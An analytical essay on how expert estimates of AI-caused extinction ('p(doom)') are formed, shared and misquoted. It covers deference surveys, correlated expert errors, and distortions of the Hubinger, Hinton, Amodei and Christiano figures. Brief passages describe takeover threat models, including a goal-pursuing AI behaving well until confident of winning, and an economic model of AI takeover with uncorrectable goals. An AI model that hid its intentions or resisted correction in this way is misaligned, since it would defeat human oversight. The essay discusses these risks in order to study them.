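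Two of Yudkowsky's early predictions clearly failed. In 1999, when he was about 20, he guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet would arrive by 2010, and he was nearly certain that people would misuse it. In 2001 he expected that between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, his small team would build an AI that surpassed humans.

The other examples are more debatable. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement who have a deep insight and write an AI that can reprogram itself, after which its abilities grow extremely fast. Hanson thought computing power and data mattered more, and both have since been central to progress in AI, though he also praised a project that now looks like a dead end. By the early 2010s, Yudkowsky's p(doom) was around 50%, based on arguments that assumed a very sudden leap in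 AI's abilities. Garfinkel considers those arguments suggestive but too incomplete to support such a high figure. He makes a similar complaint about Yudkowsky's later use of theorems about rational choice to predict how AI systems will behave.

Garfinkel concludes that Yudkowsky tends to make dramatic and overconfident predictions. He advises giving Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who has thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel still puts the existential risk from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits of percent.

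Failed predictions of extinction need careful interpretation as evidence, because no one would survive to record a correct one. A person who correctly gave a 30% chance of extinction in each of three decades would, if we survived, seem to have raised three false alarms. The nanotechnology prediction is still a fair example, because it was also about when a technology would arrive. People could have built the technology by 2010 and survived to see that part of the prediction come true, but they didn't build it.

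The strongest reply came from Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, who agreed that many people rely on Yudkowsky too much but objected to Garfinkel's method. Ngo argued that most people have no embarrassing predictions on record because they never made big claims, and that anyone breaking new ground will have a mixed record. He thought people should defer to Yudkowsky mainly about which ideas deserve attention, and he considered the effective altruists' gradual move towards Yudkowsky's position better evidence than anything in Garfinkel's list.

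Ngo also noticed that scoring public statements favours cautious people. Someone who reports an all-things-considered estimate will usually look better calibrated than someone who reports an independent impression. If listeners then prefer the first person, they defer to someone whose estimate already relies on other people's views.

Garfinkel answered that being an unusually original thinker is different from having unusually reliable credences, and that he had questioned only the reliability of the credences. Ngo has the better case about what to read, but calibration matters most when someone is deciding whether to adopt another person's p(doom) of 99%.

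Rohin Shah, whose exchange with Yudkowsky contains the second known use of the term, gave an example of how much the exact figure can matter. Suppose a funder wants to prevent a pandemic that would kill everyone. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone anyway, preventing the pandemic makes a difference in only one case out of 10,000, compared with more than half of cases if p(doom) is below 50%. Adopting Yudkowsky's estimate instead of Shah's would make the work look thousands of times less valuable.

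Ngo's response was that nobody should adopt one of Yudkowsky's beliefs without the others, such as his doubts that money can do much about AI. He also suggested correcting for overconfidence before deferring. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% confident in the claims that underlie his research and everyone else is 10% confident. A listener might halve his figure to 45%, give it 30% of the weight, and reach

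0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%

This is about twice the estimate she would reach by ignoring him, whereas deferring to him completely would give nine times that estimate. The approach is sensible, but she has to judge how overconfident he is before halving, and for that she again needs his track record.

Garfinkel later conceded that his post had done little to show how to weigh the failed predictions against Yudkowsky's experience, so his main claim lacked support. He had started with the examples that came to mind and then realised they could easily be a biased sample. He also said he might drop the example about rational choice. But he stood by the comparison between nanotechnology and AI, because founding an organisation to prevent an imminent extinction is very different from writing a foolish school essay.

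Garfinkel also argued that the first person to take a theory seriously may have done so because they are quick to become confident, and may have grown attached to it since. Someone who dismissed the theory and later took it seriously has at least shown that they can change their mind. His example is Holden Karnofsky, who was publicly sceptical of AI risk, moved towards taking it seriously, and then wrote about why he had been dismissive. This also helps with the selection problem, since Karnofsky's concern is harder to explain by saying that he was worried from the start.

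A selective list of predictions can make a forecaster look better or worse than they are. Harford recalls that Roger Babson, an early twentieth-century economic forecaster, built his reputation by advertising the predictions that came true, though his methods didn't work especially well. Only a complete record, with probabilities written down in advance, can show how reliable a person is, and few of the people who quote a p(doom) have one.

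### Can smaller disasters stand in for extinction?

Even if nobody can score forecasts of extinction, we may be able to score forecasts of events that lead up to it. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find nearer events that would tell us about the risk, and came up with 75 questions.

The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a 2026 project whose members include Tetlock, does this with AI forecasters in place of people. As Harford describes it, the systems estimate how likely AI is to cause disasters of increasing size, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. We can observe the smaller disasters, and we might learn something from them about the larger ones. The systems put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than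 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 8.5% by 2050. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a similar figure, 9%, but for the period to 2100.

AI systems have become good at forecasting ordinary questions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that one won the Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants, in September 2026, and that others came second and fifth. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a post by a forecaster who works with a company building such systems, warns that these contests are more like exhibition matches than strict tests. The systems sometimes misapply probability or are overconfident. Astral Codex Ten adds that their skill may not extend to long-range questions or to questions about AI itself. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute said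 that a system asked to assume fast progress raises all of its AI estimates without working out the consequences.

Suppose the systems nevertheless predict small AI disasters perfectly for ten years. To estimate the chance of a large disaster from that record, we would still need to know how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. Say that AI causes ten disasters in a decade that each kill at least a thousand people. A disaster that kills at least a billion is a million times larger, or six tenfold steps up. If disasters become five times rarer at each step, the chance of one that large in a decade is about 10 / 5⁶, or 0.06%. If they become only three times rarer, it is about 10 / 3⁶, or 1.4%. The second estimate is about 21 times the first, and a few years of small disasters would give little evidence about which is right.

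The frequency of smaller AI disasters may not indicate how likely extinction is. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice or a self-driving lorry that crashes can do harm without having goals. The people most worried about AI expect a takeover by systems that pursue their own goals, and such a system might behave well until it was confident of winning. There could therefore be few small disasters before that kind of catastrophe. Frequent small disasters might also lead people to make AI much safer.

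The Institute's 2026 panel shows that a group's forecast of a smaller AI disaster may not indicate how worried it is about extinction. The panel's superforecasters thought such a disaster more likely than its experts did, although superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had been far less worried than experts about extinction. If a smaller disaster happens, it will count slightly in favour of the superforecasters, the group that was less worried about extinction.

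It can also be hard to say whether a small disaster has happened. One reader of *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a comparison of forecasts from two prediction sites, asked whether a trillion dollars of losses from AI should include the fall in technology shares after the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI became popular. Most of the forecasting questions explicitly excluded losses like that, but two did not.

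Who makes the forecasts also matters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores forecasts from a survey about AI's abilities, its revenue and possible harms such as cyberattacks. Most respondents expected advanced AI fairly soon and thought the risk of catastrophe was high. Even an excellent score for this group couldn't show that worried people forecast better than unworried ones, because the survey included too few unworried people for a comparison.

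One can value this kind of forecasting and still reject every p(doom). *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* takes this position, objecting only to forecasts of existential risk. Arvind Narayanan, one of its two authors, advises the Institute's panel and thinks its work is extremely valuable.

Failure on the smaller questions would be more informative than success. If AI kills thousands of people in several separate disasters to which the systems had given very low probabilities, it would be hard to keep trusting their 0.5% or 5% for a catastrophe. Being right about every small disaster would justify trusting them about small disasters, but the sceptic at 0.12% and the worried expert at 20% could both say they had expected the same outcomes.

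## How much of the agreement within the AI safety community is independent?

A listener who can't tell which expert to trust may look at how many of them agree. Many people who work on AI safety put p(doom) at 10% or more. Their agreement would be strong evidence if they all reached that view separately, but it adds little to the opinions of a few people if most of the others got the view from them. Clarke suspected that everyone's AI timelines came from about ten people, and ran a survey to find out whom people deferred to.

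### Whom people say they defer to

In October 2022, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong answered a survey asking whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most about when advanced AI would arrive. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reported the results the following March. The two most common answers were "myself", meaning the respondent's own independent impression, and Ajeya Cotra, and both came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had written a report that forecast advanced AI by comparing the computation it might need with the computation that brains perform. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each named roughly twice as often as anyone below them. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order slightly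 but not the general pattern.

Some of these people rely on similar assumptions or arguments. Clarke therefore grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano with Cotra's report, grouped Yudkowsky with MIRI, and left Kokotajlo on his own. This reduces the five leading names to three sources, though Clarke says other groupings would also have been reasonable. Someone who checks a timeline against Cotra's, Karnofsky's and Christiano's may think she has three independent opinions when much of the reasoning behind them is shared.

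The results partly support his suspicion, since a few names dominate. But one commenter had expected less variety among the names and fewer people who said they relied on themselves. This commenter thought people with their own views might have been more eager to reply, because it is "cool" to have them. Another suggested that the survey measured whom people *claim* to defer to, since even anonymous respondents may not like admitting they have no view.

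One LessWrong reader thought they had probably answered "myself". On reflection, they had been confused, disagreed with some of other people's methods, and had largely picked up their intuitions from the people around them, who they later realised were deferring to the same few forecasters. Respondents who named someone obscure may also have been relying indirectly on Cotra or Yudkowsky. In both cases, the survey would understate how much people defer.

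The sample was small and self-selected, and Clarke doubts that it represents even the users of the two sites. He didn't ask why people deferred or how much weight they gave to each person, so someone who copied Cotra's date exactly would look the same as someone who moved their own date slightly towards it. Respondents also had to decide how closely they must examine an argument before its conclusion counts as their own, and they probably used different standards.

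### From timelines to p(doom)

Clarke asked only about timelines. Nobody appears to have run an equivalent survey about p(doom), so applying his results to it is an inference, though a plausible one, because several of the people his respondents named are also well known for their views on the risk. People may defer even more about p(doom), since it is harder to check than timelines. But they may also defer to different people, since a respondent who admired Cotra's work on computing power had no particular reason to trust her about whether AI systems will try to take over.

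A 2021 survey and one forecast of its results give some indirect evidence about p(doom). *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* reports that the survey went to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, of whom 44 replied. Before the results came out, a forum user writing under *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey* guessed that a quarter of the respondents would come from MIRI. The user expected those people to average 40% and everyone else 10%, for an overall mean of 17.5%. If the people at MIRI had mostly learned their views from each other, then on these guesses one organisation's opinion would make up a quarter of the responses and more than half of the mean. The user's own estimate was some way from the predicted mean, although the user expected the respondents to be better informed. The user attributed the gap partly to how heavily the survey would weight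 MIRI.

The answers in *Existential risk from AI survey results* were higher than those in surveys of similar people. A commenter suggested that people with high estimates may have been more likely to reply. The commenter also considered an explanation the survey's author had raised, that respondents had anchored on a forum discussion or wanted to please the author, who they knew thought the risk was high. These are guesses, but if some respondents did anchor or want to please, their figures weren't fully independent even though they answered separately.

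A LessWrong argument about how many researchers expect doom produced some further numbers. One participant guessed that about 35% of people working full-time on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would put p(doom) above 80%. Another offered to bet on a lower figure, and attributed the near-certainty mostly to MIRI and people who deferred to it. In a small survey from early 2021, three of 27 technical safety researchers had gone above 80% on at least one definition of the risk, and at least two of those three worked at MIRI. But a third participant had recently been to a lunch for 10 to 15 people who all put doom above 75%, and they came from several organisations. (Many of them had worked with MIRI at some time.)

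Colleagues may agree because they defer to each other, because they have persuaded each other with good arguments, or because their organisation tends to hire people who already share its view. Only three people in the survey gave a probability above 80%, which is too few to tell these explanations apart.

### How sensible people can copy each other

Agreement can spread without adding evidence even when everyone reasons well. In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) asked participants to guess which of two urns the experimenters were drawing balls from. Each participant saw a draw in private, then they announced their guesses one after another and earned money if they were right.

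Suppose one urn contains two red balls and one black, and the other contains two black and one red. The first participant sees a red ball and guesses the mostly red urn. The second also sees red and guesses the same. The third sees a black ball, but she can infer that the first two saw red. Two reds and one black make the mostly red urn twice as likely as the other, so she guesses it too. Everyone after her is in the same position and gives the same answer whatever they see, which is called an information cascade. After twenty identical guesses, an onlooker should still be only 80% confident in the mostly red urn, the same as after two, because the other eighteen guesses add no information. If the participants had shown each other their balls instead, they would almost certainly have known which urn it was.

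In the experiment, cascades formed in most rounds where the early guesses made one possible. Following the others gave each participant who did so the best chance of being paid, so it wasn't lazy or conformist. But the later participants' private information never reached anyone else.

People who state a p(doom) give a probability, whereas participants in Anderson and Holt's urn game could only name an urn. This should make it easier to infer what evidence each person has. If the third participant had been able to say "67%", the others would have known that she saw a black ball, because she would have said 89% if it had been red. But they could have worked this out only because they knew what she had heard from the participants before her. Somebody who hears a p(doom) at a party rarely knows whose figures the speaker had heard first.

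A LessWrong writer explains the problem with a jar of beans. A good way to estimate the number of beans is to average many people's guesses, since some will be too high and others too low. Suppose the first person writes down 1,000 and shows it to an expert bean-counter, who was going to write 5,000. The expert decides that his own guess is probably too high and writes 3,000 instead. This may be wise if he only wants his own guess to be accurate, but it lowers the average of the two guesses from 3,000 to 2,000. The first person's guess now has three-quarters of the weight, because it also makes up half of the expert's revised guess.

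The expert's modesty does harm only when somebody averages the guesses as if they were separate. For that purpose he should have written 5,000.

*When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites experiments by Lorenz and colleagues in which people who could see each other's predictions gave more similar ones, which can make the crowd less accurate. Independent guesses can also average out wrong. If everyone thinks the beans in a jar are larger than they are, a thousand independent guesses of how many there are will average too low. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) tested the wisdom of crowds on forecasts that professional economists had given to the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, and rejected the assumption that individual judgements scatter evenly on both sides of the truth.

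### What a second opinion is worth

When experts start from the same probability (their prior) and have independent evidence, a listener can combine their estimates by multiplying the prior odds by each expert's ratio of current odds to prior odds. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (Kahn, 2012) extends this rule to experts whose errors are correlated.

Suppose two researchers both start at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and both end at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Each has found evidence that multiplies the odds by 19/4, or 4.75. If the evidence is separate, the combined odds are

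(1/19) × 4.75 × 4.75 ≈ 1.19

which is a probability of about 54%. If the second researcher simply copied the first, there is only one piece of evidence and the answer is 20%. The listener hears the same two figures in both cases.

Double-counting can also make people underestimate the risk. If two researchers start at 20% and separate evidence takes each of them down to 5%, their combined evidence supports about 1%, but if one copied the other, it supports 5%. Sceptics who all learned the same objection to AI risk can therefore mislead a listener as much as worried people who all read the same essay.

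Most opinions are neither entirely separate nor entirely copied. Statisticians describe the cases in between with a correlation, r, which is 0 if people's errors are unrelated and 1 if everybody makes the same error. If n people are equally accurate, and every pair of them has the same correlation, their estimates are worth as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. The reason is that each person's error has a part that everyone shares and a part of their own. Averaging more people shrinks the second part towards zero but does nothing to the first. Twenty estimates with a correlation of 0.6 are worth 20/12.4, or about 1.6 independent estimates. Asking more people hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

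The table applies Kahn's model to twenty people who all start at 5% and all report 20%.

| Correlation between errors | Independent estimates that twenty are worth | Most that any number could be worth | Probability the twenty jointly support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | no limit | almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 10 | 99.96% |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 85% |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 39% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 23% |
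| 1 | 1 | 1 | 20% |

A listener who hears twenty people say 20% could reasonably end up anywhere from 20% to near certainty, depending on a correlation that nobody has measured. The 0.6 is only an illustration. Researchers usually estimate such a correlation by comparing people's errors on many questions with known answers, but p(doom) is a single question that has no answer yet. They could instead use questions about AI that will be answered sooner. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts erred in the same direction by underestimating AI progress, but four questions about AI are far too few to estimate the correlation.

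The calculations also assume that everyone started from the same prior and that the listener knows it. Kahn's model further assumes that the experts' errors, measured in log odds, follow a bell curve. The model can correct for overconfidence or underconfidence, but the figures above treat everyone as well calibrated. People who state a p(doom) surely violate some of these assumptions. Some pairs share an office and others have never met, so no single r describes them all. The exact percentages in the table therefore matter less than how quickly they fall. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) had already shown that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. Clemen and Winkler paid particular attention to bell-curve errors, which they thought would often be a reasonable approximation.

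Kahn also simulated groups of up to ten forecasters to test what happens when someone ignores the correlation between their errors. He combined their forecasts by several methods. When the errors were unrelated, treating them as independent worked as well as any other method. When the errors were correlated, the accuracy of that method fell steeply as he added forecasters. At a correlation of 0.5, a plain average did as well as his full model.

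A newcomer who averages other people's p(doom)s is therefore safer than one who multiplies them, since the average of twenty estimates of 20% is still 20%. But she may hold that estimate as firmly as if twenty people had checked it independently, which is the overconfidence Clarke worried about.

### Trusting an argument because of who makes it

People's estimates can depend on each other even when nobody copies a number. A commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* recalls reading Yudkowsky's essay series, the Sequences, in 2014 and 2015. The case for dangerous AI seemed to make sense, but the commenter was mostly deferring to Yudkowsky because he seemed so much smarter on such subjects. If asked for an independent impression at the time, the commenter could have recited the whole argument, and a survey that included both of them would have counted Yudkowsky's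 judgement twice.

Even a reader who defers to nobody may not add independent evidence, because she can only assess the arguments that reach her. One forecaster, who puts the risk at around 10%, complains that a small and intelligent community has spent years producing arguments for AI risk, while no community has put as much effort into arguments against it, because people who find the idea silly work on other things. A newcomer therefore reads the best arguments for the risk and hurried arguments against it, as she might if she learned about God only from professional theologians. She could weigh everything fairly and still make the same error as everyone else who read the same material.

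The forecaster adds that a prepared advocate can persuade doubters one at a time, even when their combined objections might be enough to outweigh the case. If ten doubters each raise a different objection, the advocate has heard each one before and has an answer ready. The forecaster also notices that people often become more worried after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the community lives, and suspects social pressure.

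A critic of this account, who thinks the risk is very high, replied that an imbalance of effort matters much less now that people have been arguing about AI risk for so long. He said it matters more when people are looking for the tenth argument than when they are looking for the thousandth, and that anyone can examine the existing arguments. He accepted that there is some social pressure inside the community but thought there was more outside, where the idea of machines killing everyone sounds like science fiction. In his experience, having peers to discuss it with made it easier to think clearly. Both men are describing their own circles, and neither offers a measurement. The forecaster's point about reading lists deserves more weight than the one about the Bay Area, because it would apply even to people who feel no social pressure.

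### Deferring at a discount

Some people allow for this by trusting the community only partly. A staff member of 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, called this deferring "at a discount" in a personal comment. The commenter listens to people who know a lot about AI and have high estimates, and finds their arguments fairly persuasive, but adopts a lower estimate because of worries about how the community forms its views. The commenter's own estimate is about 5%, partly for this reason.

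One drawback of discounting, according to the commenter, is that it probably rewards people for stating more extreme figures. A researcher who believes the probability is 40%, and knows that her audience halves whatever she says, has to say 80% if she wants them to end at 40%. Once her audience notices and starts dividing by four, even saying 100% would leave them at 25%, and a colleague who honestly says 40% would leave them at 10%.

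This is conjecture. Another commenter agreed that the incentive could exist but didn't see anyone acting on it, and there is no documented case of a person raising their p(doom) for this reason. A listener who suspects exaggeration also cannot tell it from sincere alarm.

Discounting can also create misleading agreement. If ten people hear the same 60% estimate and each lowers it to about 5%, a newcomer will meet ten people whose moderate estimates seem to confirm one another. Someone who replied to the commenter suspected that 5% is popular because people use it to mean "can't rule it out", and asked why they had settled on 1 in 20 rather than 1 in 1,000.

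### When agreement is good evidence

People who share an argument may agree because the argument is good. Mathematicians who have read the same proof can reasonably agree on the theorem without each discovering it separately. Each reader who checks the proof and finds no mistake adds some evidence, though less than someone with a different proof would.

The concern about AI doesn't seem to come entirely from one source. AI Impacts surveyed thousands of researchers, most of whom had no particular interest in the subject, and their median was still 5% or 10%. Estimates within the community also vary widely, so its members aren't all copying the same figure. But they could still share a mistaken assumption, which would move all their estimates in the same direction without bringing them closer together.

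An experiment could help to separate persuasion from deference. Researchers would recruit people who know nobody in AI safety and give them the strongest arguments on both sides, written by people who had spent equal time on them. Half of the participants would also see who made each argument and that person's p(doom). If both halves ended near the community's figures, the community's agreement would be mostly due to the arguments. If only the half who saw names and numbers did, much of the agreement would probably be deference.

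The 2023 adversarial collaboration is the closest thing so far to a test of whether people who study the arguments come to share the community's estimate. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the arguments and finished at 0.12%, which counts against the idea that everyone does. However, the organisers chose those participants because they were sceptical, and the participants knew whom they were arguing with.

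An easier test is to see how other people's estimates change when a widely trusted person changes theirs. Suppose Cotra doubled her p(doom) tomorrow and waited a month before explaining why. People who had worked out their own estimates might adjust them a little, assuming she had learned something. Those who had taken their figure from her should double it at once. Anyone who had recorded the community's estimates beforehand could count how many people did so.

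## What happens to an estimate as it is repeated?

Estimates often change as people repeat them. A headline or a list can keep the number but leave out who gave it, what event it refers to, what period it covers or what conditions it depends on. This happened to four of the best-known estimates, from Evan Hubinger, Geoffrey Hinton, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, but four famous cases can't show how common such changes are.

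### Hubinger's "more than 10%"

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which an AI model absorbs vast quantities of data. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade", but gave no probability. Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." In a follow-up, he said the risk from current models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* quotes all these posts.

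Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios, and people argued about whether to take the warnings seriously. Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public, so some saw Hubinger's reply as marketing and others as a blunder. Clement Delangue, head of the AI company Hugging Face, wrote that asking Coxon about extinction was "like asking your AC guy about climate change", according to Business Today's *Strong chance that we could all die*. But within a day, Gaydio reported, the British politician Darren Jones had cited Hubinger's comments in a letter calling for a treaty on AI.

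Coxon and Hubinger had both used the word "decade", and some reports combined their statements. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* correctly gives Hubinger's period as the next decade, but the summary above it attributes the estimate to "researchers" and changes the period to "this decade". The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributes Hubinger's number to Coxon and attaches Coxon's deadline to it, although the article credits Hubinger. The French-language Canadian newspaper L'Express kept the ten-year period but wrote that Coxon was convinced of the 10%.

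Changing the deadline makes a large difference. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean only about a 4% chance by the end of 2030, and a 10% chance by the end of 2030 would mean about 22% over the ten years. Hubinger evidently doesn't think the risk is constant, since he considers current models fairly safe. His own probability for 2030 could therefore be well below 4%, or higher if he expects superintelligence very soon. Readers can't tell from his post which is true, and those who believe the headline won't know there is any doubt.

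Attributing an estimate to a different person matters too, because people defer to a particular person for a reason. Hubinger works on making AI systems do what people intend, while Coxon worked on making them more capable. Delangue's joke would be a fair objection to taking a probability of extinction from Coxon, but a much weaker one to taking it from Hubinger. Coxon may also be more worried than the 10% suggests. He later told the BBC that there was "a strong chance that we could all die in the immediate future" if progress didn't slow down. That statement is conditional, but most people would take "a strong chance" to mean more than one in ten.

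The summary box above The Korea Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026) attributed the figure to Anthropic, although the news agency report below it attributes it to Hubinger. A company estimate would suggest that many people with access to unpublished results had agreed on a number. Financial Express' *AI could kill all humans* avoided this mistake by stating that Anthropic had not officially assigned any such probability.

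*Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) shortens Hubinger's "more than 10%" to 10%, a figure his wording excludes. A summary of the article also adds the condition "without proper safeguards". Hubinger's post has no such condition, and his figure presumably already allows for the safeguards he expects. A reader who thinks the 10% applies only without proper safeguards will conclude that the overall risk is lower than Hubinger meant.

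Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, also warned of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" that could come in the next few years. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that all three researchers had warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade". This is accurate for Coxon, but it leaves out the "similarly bad outcomes" Marks included and shortens Hubinger's period by more than half.

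A number can also mean something different to a new audience even if nobody misquotes it. Axios observed that a 10% p(doom) inside an AI company can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while almost nobody would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison helps explain the public's alarm, but an aircraft engineer would base such a figure on test results and crash records. Someone who adopts Hubinger's estimate should therefore hold it far less firmly than the engineer's.

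### Hinton's two figures

Hinton gave his two figures, an independent impression above 50% and an all-things-considered estimate of 10–20%, at a question-and-answer session with METR in June 2024.

Axios gives only the 10–20%, as Hinton's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction. Hinton would presumably want readers to act on this figure, but they can't tell that it already takes other people's opinions into account. A reader who averages it with those opinions will count them twice. Suppose nine other experts say 10%. Averaging their estimates with the middle of Hinton's public range gives 10.5%, whereas using his own impression instead gives at least 14%.

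In a more recent BBC interview, which Harford quotes, Hinton called a p(doom) of 10% "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Shortening this to "Hinton says 10%" could misrepresent him, because a person can find several figures reasonable without holding any of them. His second remark is also closer to advice against deferring.

Hinton's entry in PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* has changed over time. PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, and its list ranks people and groups by their estimates. An earlier version explained Hinton's figure with the words "wipe out humanity in the next 20 years", which specified both an event and a deadline. By May 2026 the note instead reported that he had "recently" said "Kinda 50-50" about good outcomes for humanity, and had earlier mentioned 10%. Pause IA's *Classement p(doom)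 des scientifiques*, a French ranking, has a similar note.

A 50% chance of a good outcome does not imply a 50% chance of doom. The other 50% could include futures in which AI brings mass unemployment or harsh governments but people eventually recover. If existential catastrophe accounted for only half of that remaining 50%, Hinton's p(doom) on this reading would be 25%.

The difference disappears in *The Economics of p(doom)*, a paper by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner that takes its estimates from PauseAI's list. The April 2026 version puts Hinton's p(doom) at "about 50%". PauseAI itself seems to have ranked him at less than 50%, since its May 2026 list places him below the group's founder, Joep Meindertsma, whose note implies a figure of 40%.

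The 50% in the paper happens to be close to the impression Hinton described to METR, but the note on PauseAI's list refers to a different remark, about a different event. Someone who knew about the METR session might wrongly think the paper had chosen his independent impression over his all-things-considered estimate. The reader would end up with a number near one that Hinton gave, but for the wrong reason, and wouldn't know that he had advised a lower one.

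### Amodei's 10% to 25%

Amodei's range appears to come from an October 2023 interview on the podcast *The Logan Bartlett Show*. The range covers misuse by people as well as failures of AI itself, and he gave no deadline.

The technology site eWeek attributes Amodei's 10–25% estimate to an interview with a different podcaster, Liron Shapira, and gives neither a date nor the outcome being estimated. A reader who wanted to know what Amodei meant would probably look for the wrong interview. PauseAI's list also omits the event and period his estimate covers, and describes him only as the CEO of Anthropic.

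In September 2025 Amodei told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". He may have become more worried and moved to the top of his earlier range. But "really, really badly" may also cover more outcomes than his earlier wording, "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", in which case his estimate for any one outcome might not have changed. Axios later listed this 25% with Hinton's 10–20% and described both men as having long echoed Hubinger's position. Of the three estimates, only Hubinger's has a deadline in the article, and only Amodei's leaves open whether anyone dies.

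Growiec and Prettner match one of their scenarios to Amodei's 10–25%, but they model a narrower event. In their model, doom means human extinction or permanent disempowerment after AI has taken over. They exclude accidents and deliberate misuse by people, and state that the total risk is therefore higher than the risk they analyse. Amodei's estimate includes misuse. If misuse accounted for half of his probability, the comparable range would be 5–12.5%, and it would be lower still if humanity could recover from some of the catastrophes he had in mind.

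### From Christiano's post to an economics paper

The highest of several probabilities Christiano published in April 2023 was 46%, for humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. News reports soon after gave his figure as 50%. The earlier version of PauseAI's list had the note "Cumulative risks go to 50% when you get to human-level AI" beside his name. The 50% may be the 46% rounded up, or he may have given it separately in an interview. Either way, the figure applies only if people build very capable AI.

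By May 2026 PauseAI had removed that note and left only a description of Christiano's jobs. Growiec and Prettner then cited the list as their source for saying that his p(doom) is "about 50%". They explain in a footnote that p(doom) typically refers to human extinction within the 21st century. A reader who combines the two will think Christiano gives humanity an even chance of dying out by 2100.

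His own figures were 20% for the death of most people and 22% for an AI takeover. The takeover figure is closest to what the economists mean by doom. The paper doesn't include his warning against deferring to nearly all of his numbers.

The missing condition also matters because of how the economists calculate p(doom). They start from transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people, and they use four probabilities:

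- p₁ that transformative AI arrives within the chosen period
- p₂ that it takes over, if it arrives
- p₃ that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start, if it takes over
- p₄ that people or the AI itself can't correct its goals when a conflict appears later, if the goals were good at the start

Doom can come through bad goals at the start or through a later failure to correct them, so

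p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

For a scenario they match to Hinton's supposed 50%, they choose 0.7, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6. Bad goals at the start then contribute about 25% and later failures about 23%, for a total of 48%. This total includes a 30% chance that transformative AI never arrives. If it does arrive, p(doom) in the scenario rises to 68%. Christiano's 50% is also conditional on its arrival, so with the same 70% chance of arrival, it would correspond to a total of 35%.

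Growiec and Prettner call the experts' figures "guesstimates", describe calibrating p(doom) as a daunting task with no historical precedents, and decline to predict what will happen. They know of no expert estimates of the four probabilities, so they make up their own as illustrations and tell readers not to attribute them to the people named in the table.

There is good reason to follow that instruction. In the scenario matched to the superforecasters' 0.38%, transformative AI has only a 20% chance of arriving. But the sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, most of whom were superforecasters, gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. The economists set a somewhat higher bar, requiring AI to do every valuable task, but that may not explain so large a gap. Someone who took the 20% as the superforecasters' view would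 think they were unworried because they doubted that AI would become very capable, when the sceptics were mostly unworried for other reasons.

The mistakes do little damage to the paper's argument. Growiec and Prettner ask how large a risk of doom a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster growth, and how much the planner would pay to remove the risk. They conclude that even a low probability justifies spending a lot on safety research, and this doesn't depend on whether Hinton said 15% or 50%. The mistakes do more harm to a reader who looks through the paper for an expert to defer to. That reader may trust "about 50%" more in an economics journal than on the campaign group's website where the economists found it.

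Christiano's views may also have changed since 2023. When he joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, he wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", according to Axios. "I expect" suggests a probability above 50%. Recording this as a new p(doom) would be another mistake, because he was describing what happens if alignment doesn't improve.

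### What lists of p(doom) values leave out

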